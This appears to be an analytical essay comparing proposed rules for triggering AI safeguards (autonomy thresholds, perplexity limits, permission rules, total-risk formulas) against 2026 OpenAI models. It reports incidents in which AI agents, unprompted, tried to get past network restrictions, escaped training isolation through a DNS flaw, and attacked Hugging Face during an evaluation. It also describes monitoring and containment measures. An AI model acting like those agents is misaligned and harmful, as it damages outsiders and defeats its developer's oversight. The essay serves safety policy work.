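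OpenAI argued in February that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards. That may still have been correct for that model, but five months later, in the Hugging Face incident, two newer models did what OpenAI had said would require both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. A company that finds a model lacks autonomy therefore needs to test each more agentic successor again, including research models it never plans to release.

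None of this tests whether the levels predict severe harm. An attack on a company that stores AI models and data falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The agents might have failed against better-protected targets, or might never have had a reason to attack them.

### A new attacker, but a familiar harm

Autonomy mostly increased the scale of GTG-1002's operation. The spies already intended to break into networks, and Claude let them do more with less human attention. In the theoretical formula, the number of attempts rose while the type of harm, espionage, stayed the same.

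The unauthorised attacks are harder to classify because no criminal was involved. Autonomy turned a testing task into an attack on an outsider, but the damage was still cyber damage and depended on cyber skill. OpenAI's earlier incidents show the same combination. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed, so it tried to get around its network restrictions and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and by July they could break into another company. The agents made these attempts because they were persistent, and the later attempts succeeded because of better skills and shared discoveries.

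The spreadsheet case also suggests that the tendency to look for ways past restrictions is not confined to cyber evaluations. The agent had an ordinary office task and looked for a way past its restrictions because it could not finish otherwise. It did no serious damage, but a more skilled agent with the same tendency might have.

No case meets OpenAI's strict definition of autonomous replication, since none caused severe harm and all relied on cyber skills. The Hugging Face incident fits the broader idea of loss of control in OpenAI's May 2026 framework, since the agents evaded its controls. It also resembles two of the routes to catastrophe in California's SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control, but the harm was much too small to count as catastrophic.

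The classification affects how a developer responds. Anthropic could disrupt GTG-1002 by banning its accounts and warning the victims. In July, OpenAI had no outside account to ban, so it had to shut down its own tests and restrict access to the research model. A developer whose framework treats such attacks only as cyber misuse could identify the harm correctly but prepare for an outside attacker when the attacker is its own model.

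## Proposed rules for registering general gains, tried on the models of 2026

OpenAI's risk levels gave little warning that agents would attack Hugging Face without being asked in July 2026. Most of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be more persistent and better at teamwork, and that was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. A good rule would register that kind of gain in time, without imposing strict safeguards on every slightly better model. The table lists several rules that developers have used or proposed and that might do this, plus one based on OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

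| Rule | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy threshold | A model passes a set level of autonomy, such as a time horizon | Containment and tighter security |
| Combined trigger | A model has both long-range autonomy and a dangerous level of skill in a domain | Safeguards against misalignment |
| Retest | General ability rises by a set amount, or a set time passes | New tests in every domain |
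| General limit | A measure of overall ability reaches an agreed value | No further progress until safeguards improve |
| Permission rule | A model gets tools or network access, or enters a new stage of use | Isolation, monitoring and fast shutdown |
| Total-risk judgement | The combined risk from all domains exceeds what is acceptable | Reduce the risk or hold the model back |

### Thresholds for autonomy

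OpenAI and Google both began with a separate autonomy threshold and later dropped it. The main advantage of a separate threshold is that it covers a model with no dangerous skill in any listed domain. The main objection is that nobody can measure autonomy precisely enough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty, so METR could not have determined whether the model had crossed an eight-hour threshold.

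A developer could act as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI does in cybersecurity, but this would produce more false alarms. Opus 4.5 would have triggered the eight-hour threshold even though METR's central estimate was less than five hours.

OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex using a trigger that requires both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. Such a rule does not flag models that are persistent but harmless, or skilled models that need constant help. However, it requires two uncertain tests to both come out positive. If each test detects a real capability 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the rule flags only 64% of the models that have both capabilities.

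The best reply is for the developer to presume that a model rated High in any domain has long-range autonomy until tests show otherwise. To rebut that presumption, the developer would need a test that can show a lack of autonomy, and OpenAI admitted in February that it had no definitive one.

### Retesting every domain

Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months. Anthropic once finished a round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The first policy also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for models larger than the one Anthropic had just tested. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly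 with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

A trigger based on measured ability would avoid some of this guesswork. For example, a developer could repeat every domain test whenever its best model gained five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that would happen about every four months. The index is just precise enough for this. If two models were equally capable and both scores were as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's, the newer one would score at least five points higher about one time in 20, causing some unnecessary testing.

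The stronger objection is that a retest finds only what the domain tests can detect. As in the five-domain example, every result could rise but stay below its threshold. After a general gain, a developer could widen the safety margin in every domain. It could also retest with longer tasks and larger token budgets, since AISI found that a small budget can hide about a year of progress in cyber ability.

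### A limit on general capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for industry-wide limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

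$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the $i$th token. Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower values mean better predictions. Developers compute it on text they kept out of the training data, in this case text from OpenAI's internal code.

The table's last column shows each value as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the values are in natural logarithms.

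| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking results | 47% |
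| About 0.68–0.7 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds | 50–51% |

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of text, then use methods such as reinforcement learning to draw out particular abilities. Pachocki thinks the surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so better prediction is a sign that something new is likely, even if nobody knows what to test for. Benchmarks become too easy after a few years, but he expects perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to stay informative.

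A developer can also apply the measure without working out how much of its progress came from AI, as Anthropic's research threshold requires. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and commit to staying below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also wants shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68–0.7 range before anyone uses them, but he does not propose that range or any other value as the limit.

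OpenAI's leaders developed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The paper recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations and says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor a model. It still gives no number, and it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

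### What perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. One is that developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokenizer. According to Zvi, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, said this was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggested that other developers might have to report the score per byte instead of per token.

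Another weakness is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted that the abilities in the table would appear at those values. That makes it hard to choose a limit for an ability that no model has yet shown.

The lowest achievable score is also unknown, because some text is unpredictable. Suppose no model could get below 0.6 on OpenAI's code. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.89 would then remove about a quarter of the avoidable error, while one from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Equal drops in score could therefore represent larger gains in ability as the score falls.

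Perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, which is its most serious weakness for a rule about autonomy. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

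Much of the agentic progress described earlier happened in those years, so a perplexity limit would hardly have registered the change from chatbots to agents that could complete tasks more than two hours long.

Pachocki could reply that later training can draw out only what pretraining has made possible, so a limit on pretraining still restricts the final model. But models with similar scores differed greatly in what they could do, so a safe limit would have to allow for several years of later improvements. OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations alongside perplexity is a better answer, but those evaluations would have to detect any gain in autonomy, so the original problem of measuring autonomy remains.

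The evidence for the link between perplexity and ability is also limited. Zvi notes that everything was improving over the same period, so lower perplexity may not explain the breakthrough in mathematics. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, though he doubts that it is. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the test data is private. Even so, OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing them. Comparing a model with its predecessors is also informative, even if companies can't yet compare scores with each other.

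### Safeguards by stage and permissions

A permission rule is triggered by what a model can access, so it depends less on measuring the model's ability. OpenAI has moved in this direction since the Hugging Face incident. Before the incident, the company mainly monitored internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company introduced in August. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

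OpenAI's August rule required this monitoring for training and evaluations with tools if a model was at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. The rule therefore still depended partly on a general ranking of models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools. The trigger had thus become closer to a pure permission rule.

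The November policy adds different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet and runs models inside several layers of isolation. A central "Control Room" can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff begin using a model internally, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring.

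One objection is that isolation can fail. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company replies that several protections have to fail before a model can do serious harm, and that isolation alone cannot contain a highly capable model.

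The more difficult objection is that these controls apply mainly inside the company. Customers choose many of the permissions they give to an agent, and OpenAI's controls would not bind a thief who ran a stolen model. A developer can still monitor customers who use its service, but a permission rule is much better at preventing accidents in research than determined misuse.

### One judgement of total risk

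Anthropic has used Risk Reports since February 2026 to quantify risk across all its deployed models. A developer that judges all domains together can notice when several modest rises add up to a large one. Such a judgement can also take into account permissions, the number of users and the condition of shared safeguards, which capability tests leave out.

One objection is that a company can reach almost any conclusion it wants about total risk, because there may be no score that obliges it to act and experts' estimates of the underlying quantities differ widely. Anthropic has tried to address the problem of self-assessment through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews make a biased judgement easier to catch, but they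 don't set a score at which the company must act.

A formula could. Safety regulators face a similar problem when workers are exposed to several chemicals with similar effects, and they add up each exposure as a fraction of its own limit. An AI developer could do the same with

$$I=\sum_d \frac{x_d}{T_d}$$

where $x_d$ is a model's measured risk in domain $d$ and $T_d$ is the threshold for that domain. If a model is at 60% of the threshold in each of five domains, $I$ is 3. If it is at 100% in one domain and 20% in each of the others, $I$ is only 1.8. A combined limit of 2 would catch the first model, and the ordinary domain threshold would catch the second.

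This works only if "60% of the threshold" has a definite meaning. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their thresholds in words, so they would first need to turn them into numbers, probably estimates of expected harm. These numbers would look more precise than they were, but a developer that accepted a high total would at least have to explain why.

### Amodei's legislative proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed several of these rules. In June 2026 he concentrated on domains, calling for mandatory tests for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of causing catastrophic harm.

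By 30 November, Amodei also wanted to control the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, which could make it harder for a company to reach a convenient judgement of total risk.

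Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the limit to a "control rod" in a reactor. This is a permission rule with a time limit, and developers could apply it without first finding a dangerous ability in any particular domain.

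How much the wait would slow progress depends on how heavily developers rely on the newest model to build the next generation. If a generation took four months to build and all work on it had to wait, a 90-day delay would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. Researchers would continue working with older models, though, so the slowdown would be smaller. The wait would also restrict only one use of a model. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation, because the waiting period is meant to allow time for evaluations, among other things.

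The pacing element is closer to a general limit, because it would let governments block the training or deployment of a model that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards. Zvi complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not named a specific alternative. Without a specific measure, the rule could become either a general limit or another list of domain thresholds.

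Anthropic is trying parts of the plan voluntarily. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company will test a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety or security by January.

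Critics want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would need a test for when a model had become that powerful, so it would have the same measurement problem as a general limit.

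### GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

To judge the rules, we need some idea of what each should have done. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete a long attack, so strict containment in February would probably have been unnecessary. For Sol, a useful rule would have applied before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Astra is an easy case because OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. A rule that first applied after that date would have added little.

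The levels in the table are ones that a developer could plausibly have chosen, but most are not part of any company's policy.

| Rule and level tried | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: two-hour time horizon | Very probably applies | Very probably applies | Very probably applies | Many; GPT-5 had already passed this level |
| Combined: High cyber ability and long-range autonomy | Does not apply, on OpenAI's reading of its tests | Depends on the autonomy tests before July | Probably applies | Few |
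| Retest: five-point gain on Epoch's index | Applies | Probably applies | Probably applies | Some unnecessary tests |
| General limit: log-perplexity of 0.8 | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply, but close | Probably applies | Unclear |
| Permissions: any use of tools | Applies | Applies | Applies | Nearly every agent, including weak ones |
| Total risk: limit chosen in advance | Needs an estimate across domains | Needs an estimate across domains | Needs an estimate across domains | Depends on the limit |

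The effect of the autonomy threshold would have depended almost entirely on its level. GPT-5's horizon was over two hours in 2025, so a two-hour rule would have applied well before any of the three models. A rule set at a working week might have applied to Astra, judging by The Information's report on week-long tasks, but it would probably have applied too late for Sol. A level in between might have been useful, but METR's estimate for Sol changed a great deal depending on how METR treated cheating.

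The combined trigger would have avoided a false alarm in February if OpenAI's tests were right. If OpenAI had instead presumed autonomy in any model with High cyber ability, the rule would have covered both GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol. OpenAI would then have had to apply misalignment safeguards months before the attack, including to a model that probably did not need them. That extra burden seems acceptable, since OpenAI's monitoring uses only about a fifth as much computing as the work it covers.

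GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed a retest because it scored about six points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The top score had risen about six more points by June, so Sol would probably have needed one too if it was near the frontier. But better tests might not have changed Sol's cyber level, since OpenAI already rated it High and it never completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. A six-month deadline counted from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have fallen on 5 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

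The perplexity limit performs worst on Sol. If Sol's base model scored close to Microsoft's 0.819, a limit of 0.8 would have let it through. A limit of 0.82 might have stopped it, but nobody would have had a clear reason to choose that number beforehand. The research model is even harder to catch, because neither perplexity nor a trigger based on scale would necessarily have registered its extra persistence and teamwork.

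Only the permission rule would clearly have covered the research model before the attack, because those agents had tools regardless of their measured ability. Even that rule might have failed, since OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and let the test continue. The August requirement to pause unless staff can quickly dismiss an alert is therefore at least as important as the wider monitoring.

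The effect of judging total risk is the hardest to assess, because it depends on estimates for every domain and on a limit chosen beforehand. A crude substitute is to count the domains in which a model is High. OpenAI had treated biology as High since July 2025, so if GPT-5.3-Codex was High there too, the count rose from one to two in February. That rise would have served as a warning five months before the attack. The count would probably have stayed at two for Sol, so there would have been no new warning when the more persistent agents arrived.
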